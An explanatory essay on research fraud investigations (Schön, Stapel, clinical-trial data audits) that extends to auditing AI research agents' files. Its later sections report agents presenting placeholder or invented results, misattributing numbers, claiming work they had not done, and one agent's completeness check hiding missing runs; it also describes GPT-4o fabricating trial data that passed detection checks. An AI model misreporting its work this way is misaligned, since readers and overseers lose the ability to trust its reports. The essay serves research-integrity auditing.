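# Agent execution logs and transcripts compared with the missing raw data of human research fraud

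## What was missing in the Schön and Stapel cases, and how was fraud shown without it?

Jan Hendrik Schön was a physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American company Lucent. For about two years around 2001, he and his coauthors reported that they could make organic materials behave as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Other groups tried and failed to repeat the work. In the spring of 2002, physicists inside and outside the company noticed that figures from different papers looked alike, although they were supposed to show different things. In late May, Bell Labs asked a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University to find out why.

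Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, began by asking for the raw data behind some of Schön's papers, meaning the first recorded observations, before any processing or selection. The files no longer existed. Schön had deleted virtually all of them, reportedly because his old computer did not have enough memory, and he had not systematically kept proper laboratory records. No working device survived on which anyone could repeat a measurement. Some had broken during measurement, some had broken in transit, and the rest had been thrown away. Key processing equipment had also stopped giving the results that the experiments depended on, including the machine at Schön's old doctoral laboratory at the University of Konstanz that he had used to deposit the thin insulating films for his devices.

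With minor exceptions, Schön had made the devices, taken the measurements and processed the data alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. The usual substitutes for a missing notebook, such as examining the sample, measuring it again or asking a coworker, were unavailable too. None of the explanations for what was missing is absurd on its own, since old computers did fill up and delicate devices do break. Having so many of them is cause for unease, but it doesn't establish fraud.

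### What the drafts gave away

The committee used early electronic drafts, which still existed for many of the papers and contained the data files behind their plots. These were processed data, meaning files and figures derived from raw data or, in a fraud case, possibly made up. The embedded files let the committee compare curves number by number, which is hard to do with a printed graph.

The clearest example came from a paper claiming that polythiophene, a plastic, became superconducting when a gate voltage packed enough charge into its surface. A figure plotted resistance against temperature at four charge densities. According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), the committee found that dividing one of the curves for the two highest densities by 3.96 gave the other, except at a single point below the transition temperature.

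Every measurement has random error, so the ratio of the two resistances should vary from one temperature to the next, even if a law of physics made the curves proportional. Instead, the ratio is 3.96 at nearly every temperature, which means that one curve repeats the other's random errors on a larger scale. The curves look like two experiments because they lie at different heights on the plot. Schön conceded that the data were not valid but could not explain how they had arisen, and Beasley and colleagues called this a clear, unambiguous case of misconduct.

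Some of the data looked wrong even without a second curve for comparison. Schön's preprint on how he made his insulating films included a distribution of the electric fields at which the films broke down. It followed a Gaussian curve very closely, although physicists would have expected another shape. The committee calculated that such precision would take 5000 measurements. In a paper on carbon-60, one of twenty resistance curves dropped into superconductivity far more sharply than it should in a nearly two-dimensional layer. Most of that curve was a mathematical function. Schön admitted that he had substituted it for the measurements above the transition temperature because, as Physics Today quotes him, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better."

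The committee examined 24 allegations, drawn from complaints about 25 papers. It found misconduct in 16, some of them interrelated. It called six more troubling but found no compelling evidence of misconduct in them, and the other two had no clear relationship to any publication. It cleared all the coauthors of misconduct. Bell Labs fired Schön immediately.

### What the missing files cost the inquiry

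Without original data, devices or witnesses, the committee could not determine whether any of the effects were real, so it made no judgment on that question. Schön continued to maintain that he had observed them.

The missing raw data also made it hard to tell fabrication from falsification. Fabrication is reporting data that nobody produced. Falsification is changing, omitting or misdescribing data so that the report misrepresents the research. A curve that appears under two labels is false under at least one of them, but it may still be a genuine measurement, and only the raw file could confirm that. Schön used this uncertainty in his defence. Where a whole data set stood in for the wrong material, he said this could have been an honest mistake. Where he had spliced curves or inserted functions, he said he wanted a more convincing picture of behaviour he had really seen. The committee answered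 the first defence by pointing out how often the mistake recurred. It ruled the second practice unacceptable whatever lay behind it, which was probably the only ruling it could make.

The deleted raw files are the most obvious evidence that could have settled the six undecided allegations, though some might have stayed undecided even with them. It seems clear that the surviving documents determined how far the inquiry could go. With one exception, Schön volunteered nothing about a questioned result until the committee showed him documentary evidence. Beasley and colleagues wrote that his failure to keep the files compounded the problem, but their case against him is based on the curves.

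### Stapel's data files

Diederik Stapel was a Dutch social psychologist well known for eye-catching experiments on subjects such as power and stereotyping. He became dean of his faculty at Tilburg University in 2010, and the university suspended him in September 2011. The three universities where he had worked then each set up a committee, named after its chair: Levelt at Tilburg, Noort at Groningen and Drenth at Amsterdam. Their joint final report, *Falende wetenschap* (2012), or *Flawed Science* in its English version, covers all 137 of his publications.

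In this case there usually was a data file, complete and ready to analyse. It just had nothing underneath it.

The committees reconstructed how Stapel worked. He and a partner, typically a doctoral student, would develop a theory and design an experiment in detail. The partner prepared all the materials in the right quantities, including instructions, questionnaires, pictures and sweets for the participants. Often the partner also drew up, at Stapel's request, a table of the results that the theory predicted. Stapel then took over alone. He said he had excellent contacts at schools, where assistants would run the study and code the answers, but nobody ever met these assistants. In fact he loaded the questionnaires into his car, dumped them in a container, and typed up a data file at his computer with a blank questionnaire in front of him. A few weeks later the partner received the file, or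 sometimes only tables of means and test results, and could start writing. The equivalent in a paper by an AI agent, a language model that runs experiments on a computer by itself, would be a number that no program run produced.

That was the most common method at Tilburg. In other cases Stapel offered colleagues an "old data set" that happened to fit what they needed. He told people in Tilburg that data came from Groningen, and vice versa. At Groningen he also altered real data. Students collected the answers, a student assistant typed them in and sent the file directly to Stapel, and he changed it before it went to the doctoral student. Once, after comments from a journal, he took a data set back for "further analysis" and returned it with about ten extra observations, after which the data supported every hypothesis.

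For some of the altered studies, the committees obtained both the assistant's file and the version that reached the doctoral student. The differences between them show what Stapel changed. This is by far the best evidence in the case because it needs no statistics, but it exists only because someone other than Stapel had kept an earlier copy.

### What the whistleblowers and the committees tested

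According to the committees, three young researchers in Stapel's own department watched for months until they had enough details to show that something was wrong, then went to the head of department in late August 2011. Scientific American reported that they had found irregularities in published data. Three other young researchers had earlier gone to faculty administrators about irregularities in data sets that Stapel had supplied, and two professors had noticed data that looked too good to be true, but nobody had followed up on any of this.

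The Levelt, Drenth and Noort Committees use "data" to mean the coded matrix, with one row per participant and one column per variable, which is already processed data. The Levelt Committee had such files for 38 of the 46 experimental papers it judged. It had the raw data, the filled-in questionnaires, in two cases.

So the statisticians had to work from the data matrices. Copying was hard to see in a file as Stapel had delivered it, so they sorted the rows by outcome score instead of participant number, which revealed duplicated answers. For some experiments they also simulated how many identical rows chance alone would produce. In one paper, two questions had identical scores for all 55 participants. In another, 15 of the 32 cells in a table repeated the same means and standard deviations, and eight of the cells reappeared in a table in a different article.

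Other tests checked for features of real data that someone inventing data forgets to include. People who fill in questionnaires by hand skip some questions, but Stapel's data had almost no missing answers. Two independent runs of the same condition should differ slightly by chance, but in one article the means of all the repeated conditions agreed to four decimal places. In another, 24 statistical tests called F-tests all gave values below 1, each "confirming" that two groups did not differ. Even when there is no real difference, about a third of such tests give a value above 1, so 24 values below 1 in a row are very unlikely.

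The size of Stapel's reported effects was further evidence of fraud. To establish a standard for comparison, master's students at Tilburg went through recent issues of two leading social psychology journals and noted how much of the variation in the outcome each experiment explained. The average was 22 per cent, and four in five experiments explained less than 35 per cent. Some of Stapel's papers reported 85 or 95 per cent.

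The reliability of a scale also limits how large an effect can be, whatever is normal in the field. If a scale has a reliability of 0.4, then 60 per cent of the variation in its scores is measurement noise, and no experimental treatment can explain more than the other 40 per cent. Several of Stapel's papers reported enormous effects on scales whose reliability was close to zero or negative, meaning that answers to questions on the same topic were unrelated. The Levelt Committee remarked that the pattern in one such paper fitted someone inventing the averages first, then filling in individual answers to produce them, and forgetting that the answers ought to correlate.

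The committees ran a related check on causal order. Suppose an experimental treatment (X) raises people's fear (Z), and that fear changes their judgments (Y). If X affects Y only through Z, then X should affect Z more strongly than it affects Y, and its effect on Y should nearly disappear among people who are equally afraid. Someone who makes up the figures one pair of variables at a time will not think of this. The committees repeatedly found that the effect on Y was larger, and treated this as a reason to look further into the file.

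Where the research materials also survived, the committees could compare them with the published text and did not need to rely on probabilities. One paper on status and debt among adolescents stated that each participant's neighbour had rated his or her attractiveness and that teachers had supplied the school grades. The instructions and questionnaires showed that the participants had rated themselves and recalled their own grades. The committees' definition of fraud included a false account of the experiment on crucial points, so they listed this paper as fraudulent.

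The statistical work mattered even though Stapel had confessed. He gave the committees a list of fraudulent publications in September 2011, but warned that he might be wrong and that he no longer knew whether some papers were fraudulent. The Levelt Committee's published grounds record no admission from him for at least five of the fraudulent papers, so the findings on those had to rest on the files and materials.

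### Where the files ran out

The final count is 55 publications with established fraud, 34 from the Levelt Committee and 21 from the Noort Committee. Ten doctoral theses by Stapel's students also contain chapters based on fraudulent data. The committees found none of these students or any other coauthor complicit. For a further ten publications they spoke only of "evidence of fraud". (The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) gives eleven, but the committees' own lists add up to ten.)

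The weaker label follows the state of the records closely.

| Committee | Experimental papers | With data files | With research materials | Fraud established | "Evidence of fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelt (Tilburg) | 46 | 38 | 33 | 34 | 0 |
| Noort (Groningen) | 45 | 29 | 12 | 21 | 3 |
| Drenth (Amsterdam) | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The last two columns count all publications, and the Tilburg figure includes a few theoretical pieces that rest on fraudulent experiments.

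Groningen allows a useful comparison, because the same committee judged papers with and without files. By its own count, it had neither data nor materials for 17 articles and could work only from what Stapel had published. It named three of these, but only as showing evidence of fraud. Among its other papers, about 28 of them experimental, it established fraud in 21. The lost files may not account for the whole difference. The papers without data tend to be older, and Stapel told the committees that his practice had been "grey" in Amsterdam and turned "black" in Groningen, so there may have been less fraud to find in them. Without the files, nobody can tell how much of the difference arose because Stapel was more honest earlier and how much because the committee had less to examine.

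None of the original data remained from Stapel's years in Amsterdam, where he worked from 1994 to 1999. The Drenth Committee rated each paper on a scale from no indication of fraud to a strong one, and reported the seven that fell in the top two levels. It wrote that the statistical likelihood of fraud was high but did not amount to legal proof, since the original data were gone and Stapel denied any fraud in those years. His doctoral thesis also dated from this period. In 2011, the university had been unable to determine whether the thesis was fraudulent, partly because some of the original records no longer existed, according to *Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies* (2011), a news report in Science. The final report, a year later, found strong indications of fraud in two chapters. Stapel returned his doctorate voluntarily, so nobody had to decide what the findings meant for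 his degree.

The committees saw another limit to these methods. The tests worked because Stapel filled in his matrices naively, and the committees expected later fraudsters to generate plausible noise with the simulation tools in ordinary statistical packages. They therefore pressed for storage of the raw material (completed questionnaires, recordings and laboratory data) in a form that nobody can alter after the experiment.

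*The Smeesters affair*, a set of statistical notes on another Dutch investigation, points out that when there are odd patterns but no protocols, original data sets or log books, "one can only guess how these patterns arose". The cause need not be fraud, which requires an intention to deceive.

Raw data was also missing in the case of Jens Förster, a social psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and nobody confessed. A complaint in 2012 pointed out that in his experiments the control group's average fell almost exactly midway between those of the two treated groups, far more regularly than chance should allow. Förster had the data files but no longer had the paper questionnaires, which he said he had thrown away when he moved to a smaller office. In 2014 the national research integrity board, LOWI, concluded that someone must have manipulated the data in one of his papers. Förster denied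 having done so and disputed the verdict. Because the questionnaires were gone, nobody could check even a few dozen rows of the file against them, and the two sides were left to argue about how likely the results were.

### What missing records prove in law

The US regulations on misconduct in research funded by the Public Health Service contain the most explicit rule on whether missing records can themselves count against a researcher, and that rule has changed. The regulations did not govern Schön, who worked in a corporate physics laboratory, or Stapel, but they are a useful standard for judging both cases.

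Under the 2005 version, at 42 CFR 93.106, the institution had to prove misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that misconduct was more likely than not. Missing or unproduced records were evidence of misconduct if the institution showed that the researcher had intentionally, knowingly or recklessly destroyed them, failed to keep them despite having the opportunity, or kept them but failed to produce them in time. The institution also had to show that this conduct departed significantly from accepted practice in the field.

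The Department of Health and Human Services revised the rules in 2024, and institutions have had to follow the new text since the start of 2026. The provision, now 42 CFR 93.105, is much narrower. The revision removed the clause about never having kept records and the reference to recklessness. Destroying records is now evidence of misconduct if the researcher did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Failing to provide records is evidence if the researcher claims to have them but refuses to hand them over.

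Under the old rule, an institution could have used Schön's deletions and missing notebooks directly as evidence of misconduct, provided that it could show recklessness and a clear departure from what physicists normally did. Under the present rule, it would first have to show that he deleted the files after he had heard of the allegations, and a full disk would suggest that he deleted them earlier. If Förster threw out his questionnaires when he said he did, their absence would not count against him. The change is defensible because honest people lose records, and in many fields nobody told them to keep any. But it also puts a researcher who never writes anything down in a better position, on this one point, than one who panics and deletes records after hearing of an allegation.

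In practice, an institution has to prove its case from the evidence that survives. The Dutch committees did so under a stricter test than the American one, since they spoke of proof only where no reasonable doubt remained. Under the American standard of "more likely than not", fraud might well have counted as proven in some of the Amsterdam papers.

### Who had asked to see more

In both cases much of the processed data survived, largely because Schön and Stapel had to share it in order to publish. Schön could delete the files on his own computer, but he had already sent coauthors drafts with the numbers in them. Stapel needed partners to write the papers, so even if he threw away questionnaires, he had to give those partners something to analyse. Other people therefore had the processed data for years before anyone examined it with suspicion.

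Few people asked for the underlying records. Bertram Batlogg, Schön's senior coauthor, did request additional data and experimental details at the time, but later accepted that his requests had not been enough. Bell Labs managers heard of problems in the autumn of 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping rather than fraud. After the affair, the company began to require its researchers to archive their computer files and to mark changes with visible strikeouts, as in a paper notebook.

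Colleagues and students who asked Stapel for raw data got excuses, and sometimes threats and insults. A master's student who found suspicious patterns in a file was told that anyone who wanted a job there had to show she could finish things and just write up the results. When Stapel saw boxes of completed questionnaires in a doctoral student's room, he wanted them thrown out. She said she had to keep them for five years. He told her this was unnecessary, and that people who wanted to commit fraud would manage it anyway.

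Most people, though, never asked for the data. At Groningen the second supervisors of Stapel's students concentrated on the writing and the argument and paid little attention to the data, and the students regarded having someone else enter their data as a luxury. In a letter with the other two chairs, Levelt (2013) wrote that "no suspicion of fraud whatsoever arose" among 70 coauthors, the journals' reviewers and 18 doctoral examination committees. The Noort Committee had to ask the coauthors in a questionnaire whether they had ever seen the raw data. Many journals had required authors to sign a guarantee that data and materials were available, but the journals did not check, and authors often ignored the guarantee.

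## How much more do checkers of human research find when they see the raw data?

Hardly anyone asked Schön or Stapel for the data beneath a result, so their cases cannot show what routine requests would have turned up. The journal Anaesthesia provides some evidence. By 2017 John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist and one of its editors, had become so concerned about false data that he decided to analyse every randomised controlled trial submitted to it. (Such a trial assigns patients to treatments by chance and compares the results.)

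Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, reported on the 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a manuscript with the usual averages and percentages for every trial, and for 153 he also had individual patient data, a spreadsheet with one row per patient. He judged that data were false in 67 of those 153 trials (44 per cent), but in only 6 of the other 373 (2 per cent).

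Such a spreadsheet is still processed data, like Stapel's files, but it gives a checker far more to examine. A typical manuscript reported about ten averages for the patients' characteristics at the start of the trial, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured the cells by value so that repeats stood out, plotted each column in the order the authors had supplied, and simulated how often chance would produce the runs he saw. He also recalculated the averages and compared them with those in the manuscript.

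He counted data as false if he found copied tables or figures, duplicated rows or columns, impossible values or incorrect calculations. This definition is broader than fraud because it can include honest mistakes. He called trials "zombies" if he thought they were so badly flawed that a journal would have retracted them. He found 40 zombies among the 153 trials with spreadsheets and 3 among the 373 without.

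### Working out the odds ratio

The usual way to compare the two groups is an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it.

| | False data found | None found | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 67 | 153 − 67 = 86 | 67 / 86 = 0.779 |
| Without patient data | 6 | 373 − 6 = 367 | 6 / 367 = 0.01635 |

Dividing 0.779 by 0.01635 gives 47.7, or about 48.

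Carlisle found false data in 43.8 per cent of trials with spreadsheets and 1.6 per cent of those without, or about 27 times as often. The odds ratio of 48 is larger than this because false data were common among the trials with spreadsheets. Carlisle's own odds ratio of 47 comes from a regression that adjusted for when the trial arrived and how improbable its starting averages were. Its 95 per cent interval is wide, from 17 to 144, largely because only six trials without spreadsheets contained false data.

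### Who had to send a spreadsheet

The odds ratio doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the data, because the two groups of trials also differed in other ways. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for a spreadsheet only when he was already suspicious, for reasons such as earlier false data from the same authors, text copied from another paper, or treatment groups that were implausibly similar at the start. He obtained 16 spreadsheets this way and found false data in eight.

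The journal then began to ask for patient data on submission for all trials from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also asked for the data behind every trial it had provisionally accepted. Once most requests were routine, the share of spreadsheets with false data fell only from 50 per cent to 43 per cent (59 of 137). It should have fallen sharply if suspicion explained Carlisle's result.

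It is fairer to compare all the trials from before the change with all those after it, regardless of who supplied a spreadsheet. Carlisle found false data in 12 of 314 trials (4 per cent) before the change and 61 of 212 (29 per cent) after it. The mix of countries can't explain this rise, because the seven countries supplied 59 per cent of the trials in both periods. His counts also allow the same comparison within each country.

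| Country | False data, before the change | False data, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4 of 47 | 23 of 49 |
| South Korea | 2 of 61 | 5 of 26 |
| India | 1 of 27 | 7 of 17 |
| Japan | 0 of 19 | 2 of 16 |
| Egypt | 5 of 25 | 7 of 7 |
| Iran | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Turkey | 0 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| All seven | 12 of 184 (7%) | 50 of 126 (40%) |
| All others | 1 of 130 (1%) | 12 of 86 (14%) |

(In each period, the country counts add up to one more case than Carlisle gives in his text.)

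In the seven countries, the rate rose about sixfold when the journal started routinely asking for spreadsheets. This is probably the best single figure from the study. It is much smaller than 48, but it does not depend on which trials aroused suspicion. It somewhat understates what a spreadsheet adds, because 18 of the 126 later trials came without one.

Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had starting averages that passed Carlisle's statistical test, so he could not have got the same result by asking for data only when a manuscript looked odd.

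### One person's judgement

Carlisle wrote that his paper's most important problem was that it recorded his opinion. He judged the trials alone and knew who had written them. He was more willing to give up on a trial if its authors had previously submitted a zombie trial, and he wondered whether this had magnified any bias he had against submissions from China and Egypt. Ioannidis (2020) pointed out in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, an editorial published with the study, that there was no measure of how often two checkers would agree.

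The same person judged the trials before and after the policy change, so a constant bias would not by itself produce the jump. But a spreadsheet with thousands of cells offers more chances to see a meaningless pattern. Ioannidis accepted that some of the anomalies might be due to chance but thought most were very unlikely to be.

There were errors in the other direction too. Carlisle spent hours editing one provisionally accepted trial and noticed only at its fourth revision that sequences of numbers repeated within one treatment group. The authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. The journal published another zombie trial in March 2019 and asked for its patient data the same month. Carlisle saw the copied segments in the spreadsheet's 536 rows only when he sorted them by age, height and weight, much as the Dutch committees had sorted Stapel's files by outcome.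 Three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with a changed age, height or weight, which he discovered only when he looked at the three spreadsheets together.

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the trials submitted after the policy change. They reused Carlisle's verdicts, so they did not check them independently, but they could test whether the manuscripts and public registrations alone would have exposed the bad trials. They classed 62 trials as "concerning" and 35 of these as "problematic", their term for zombies. The journal had patient data for all 35. This is partly circular, because a checker has to see the patient data to judge it fabricated.

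The 35 problematic trials looked ordinary on paper. Their authors had registered 94 per cent of them in advance, against 93 per cent of the rest. The teams were somewhat smaller, with a median of five authors instead of seven. All 35 trials were from a single hospital or centre, but so were 168 of the other 174. Reviewers of medical evidence often use a standard checklist to rate a trial's risk of bias. On that checklist, 12 of the 35 came out as high risk, a lower share than the 12 of 27 among the milder cases.

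*Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool* (Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues, 2023) describes a blinded test done outside the journal. A reviewer received 13 data sets without the names of the authors, countries or journals. Five came from trials with known problems. The reviewer rejected those five after checking the patient data alone, and eventually passed the other eight. This shows that a checker can recognise bad data without knowing whose they are, although the test was small and problems that editors already knew about may be easier to see than most.

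The same team also tried the tool on 116 trials in newborn babies. They excluded 3 of the 73 trials that shared patient data (4 per cent) and 9 of the 43 that did not (21 per cent), which looks like the reverse of Carlisle's pattern. In this project, though, trial authors chose whether to share, and those with something to hide presumably chose not to. Failure to communicate was also one of the grounds for exclusion. Seeing the data still revealed more problems, with at least one possible problem in 57 of the 73 data sets. Most were minor or honest errors, which the investigators helped to resolve. A checker who can see the underlying record will therefore find many more faults, but most of them may be harmless.

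### When the journal asked everyone

From June 2023 to February 2024, the journal *Anaesthesia* requested patient data and statistical code for every trial it sent out for peer review, whatever the country and whether or not anything looked wrong. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports the results. The editors missed eight trials before rejecting them and could not open the data for two more, which left 68. Researchers supplied patient data for 59 of these (87 per cent), although 53 of the 68 manuscripts had no statement about whether data were available. Complete code came with only 24.

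In six cases, the authors replied to the data request that they had found errors in their own manuscript, with no other prompting. Another trial's authors withdrew it without sending data. The six replies suggest that a request can have an effect before anyone opens a file, but there was no comparison group that received no request, and some of the six might have found their mistakes anyway.

The letter gives no new rate of false data. Bramley thought the files would in principle allow someone to reproduce the results for 32 of the 59 data sets, but he lacked the resources to compare the values. Ioannidis reported that Carlisle had spent about three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet, and Carlisle needed more than 24 hours for the zombie that the journal had published. At three hours each, the 59 data sets would take one person more than four working weeks. Bramley reported in a 2025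 conference abstract, *Requiring clinical trial patient level data when a manuscript is accepted*, that an editor at Anaesthesia now routinely reproduces the findings of trials that the journal is about to accept, but other journals may lack the people and expertise to do this.

A request for data also needs a consequence behind it, such as refusal to publish. In 2024, the BMJ, a general medical journal, made open patient data a condition of publishing a trial. *Availability of individual patient data*, a 2026 preprint, found that the share of BMJ trials with open data rose from 0 of 32 in 2023 to 19 of 33 in 2025. In five comparable journals with weaker rules, the share was between 0 and 5.6 per cent. However, seven BMJ articles linked to a repository that contained no data.

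### Manuscripts that disappeared

In *No raw data, no science* (2020), Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor-in-chief of the journal *Molecular Brain*, looked back on 180 manuscripts he had handled between early 2017 and September 2019. He had returned 41 of them before review with a request for raw data, such as uncropped gel images and the individual measurements behind each graph. Researchers withdrew 21 of the 41 and sent material for the other 20. He rejected 19 of those because the material was insufficient. In seven of the 19, the raw data did not match the results in the manuscript, and in two he found duplicated or cut-and-pasted images. The remaining manuscript went on to review and publication.

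Fourteen of the 40 failed manuscripts later appeared in other journals, 12 of them in journals whose policies required or recommended that authors share raw data with readers on request. Miyakawa requested the raw data for those 12 papers. Ten groups of authors did not answer, one declined, and one sent data for a single sample per condition, where there should have been six.

Miyakawa suspected that in some cases the data had never existed. He may well be right, but we can't tell from his numbers how often this happened. He asked for raw data only when results looked "too beautiful to be true", so the 41 manuscripts he queried are a poor guide to the other 139. Authors may have withdrawn to avoid spending days gathering files that another journal would not ask for. In his letter he also demanded exact p values and corrections for multiple tests, which might have put off some authors, though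 he doubted that this was the main reason. No institution investigated any of the cases for his study. His estimate that more than a quarter of the 180 manuscripts might involve fabrication is based on two informal Twitter polls in which researchers guessed at the proportions.

Several differences probably explain why a higher share of authors, 87 per cent, sent their data to Anaesthesia. Miyakawa wrote to authors he already doubted, while Anaesthesia wrote to everyone. He also rejected incomplete material, whereas Bramley counted a data set as provided without checking it against the manuscript. A withdrawal is a good reason to look further, but the seven mismatches are better evidence than all 21 withdrawals because in those cases there were data to compare with the manuscript.

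### Invented spreadsheets

Patient data help expose fabrication mainly because people are bad at inventing them. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers made up results for a well-known psychological task, and the team compared 28 of these data sets with 21 that were probably genuine. Tests of variances, effect sizes and relationships between variables separated the two fairly well to excellently, but tests of digits did no better than chance. The team advised against using such tools widely or automatically, because invented data may look irregular on one test and normal on another. It recommended comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic, since the tests may produce many false alarms or misses when their assumptions do not hold.

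Ioannidis pointed out that Carlisle found mostly crude fabrication, such as large blocks of cells pasted from one part of a spreadsheet to another. The Dutch committees had expected later fraudsters to do better with simulation software, and language models have since made this easy. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 12 data sets for fictional eye trials. The team ran 304 checks, and 103 found signs of fabrication, including patients whose names did not fit their sex and first visits that fell on weekends. The team then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding such mistakes and had a customised version of the model produce 12 more data sets. Only 14 of 304 checks on these found signs of fabrication, and four of the 12 data sets passed as authentic. That was in November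 2024, and newer models are probably better at fabricating data.

Further tests on the spreadsheet might not catch those four. A shared data set is a final version, as Ioannidis noted, and may have gone through tens of rounds of cleaning and changes since someone entered the first values. (The saved record of an AI agent's work, called its trace, can preserve such intermediate steps, which is one reason to expect auditors to gain from reading it.) To find out whether the patients in a well-made spreadsheet ever existed, someone would have to look for their records at the hospital.

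## Can the numbers in an agent's paper be traced to the runs that produced them?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Agents that do computational research run their experiments as programs, which write results to files in a working folder as they go. Asking for that folder is the closest counterpart to Carlisle's request for a trial's spreadsheet. It can give a checker more than Carlisle got from a spreadsheet, because it may hold the output of every run, including runs the paper leaves out.

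Early checks of such folders found unreliable numbers. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Code carry out ten machine-learning projects. In eight, it reported results from synthetic or placeholder data, often after a program had crashed. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found incorrect or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts by an early automated research system. Those models are long out of date, but the findings probably helped make "fabrication" the usual word for problems in agents' papers.

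### A benchmark that kept the files

In October 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues published a much larger test in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups. Nine agents attempted all 15, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. The team released the full working folders.

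Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a task description setting out the conditions for success and the rules of conduct. One rule was that every number in the agent's paper had to trace to an entry in the logs. Agents had no time limit. When one stopped, the team relaunched it up to five times to review and finish its work.

OpenAI's language model GPT-6-Astra judged every submission four times, checking its integrity before its scientific merit. To pass the integrity check, a submission had to meet every criterion, and 21 of the 135 did. GPT-6-Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, produced 11 of the 21. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol produced six and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced four. The other six agents had none. No submission met all the conditions the scientists set.

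The standard is severe because a submission had to meet every one of about 18 integrity criteria. An agent that met each one 95 per cent of the time, independently, would meet all of them only about 40 per cent of the time. But this doesn't explain the weaker results. If 90 per cent of the criteria had been enough, the three leading agents would have had 31 passes between them, and the other six would still have had none.

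Lee and colleagues sorted the violations in the 114 failures into overlapping groups. In 90 submissions the paper and the code disagreed, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Only two presented values typed into a program as if the program had computed them. Required files or records, such as a plan dated before the evaluation runs, were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions.

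One example shows how work can go missing without anyone inventing a result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The model then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, even though four planned runs were missing.

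The judge was the same model as the best-scoring agent, so it may have favoured that agent's work. To test how much this mattered, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions using the same criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, compared with the original judge's six. Both judges found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' work, so favouritism is unlikely to explain that lead. The total of 21 passes is much less certain, and a different judge might well have passed many more.

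### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 failures as "not honest", a label that covers several faults. For example, if an agent's paper gives an error rate that its files do not support, the agent has fabricated the value if no program ever produced it, or misattributed it if a program produced it for another experiment, metric or run.

Schön's missing raw files left a similar question open, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues had the agents' files and could try to trace the numbers. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the files, and could open other files.

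| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source: the value appears only as some other result | 47 |
| Not found in the available files | 6 |
| Not a result (a setting, or an extraction error) | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89 per cent) were somewhere in the agent's files. The sample contained extra numbers that the team's software had certified, so the team also weighted it to represent all the eligible numbers in those papers. The weighted share was 81 per cent.

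Some papers mislabel their numbers. One reported a relative error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from a different run. Another credited the proposed method with a fidelity of 0.9992, which belonged to the baseline it was supposed to beat. A third presented the value from one random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) as an average over three.

The six numbers that the annotators could not find were not necessarily fabricated. Some were quoted from earlier literature, and an agent may have calculated others while writing without saving the result.

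Both annotators were among the study's authors. They worked without seeing the software's verdicts and agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled. Four of those agreements came only after the first annotator corrected labels that broke the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all to "wrong source". The count of 158 traceable numbers is therefore, if anything, slightly too high.

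How a bad number can be fixed depends on whether it was fabricated or misattributed. A fabricated result has no correct version, so somebody has to run the experiment. If the result was misattributed, the right value may already be in the folder, in which case the agent can correct the paper in minutes. To prevent misattribution, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend giving saved results descriptive names and having a program insert them into the paper, so that the agent never retypes them.

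Misattribution still misleads readers, who will think the new method works if they see the baseline's fidelity under its name, just as they would if the agent had made the number up. The distinction also doesn't cover false statements about procedure. The official judge's notes include a paper that claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine, and another that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. An investigator might call either claim falsification if it appeared in a human researcher's paper.

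### Why searching for the value fails

The obvious automatic test is to search the files for the reported number. In the study, 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers passed this test, depending on the sample. Nearly all the misattributed ones were bound to pass, since they are in the files by definition.

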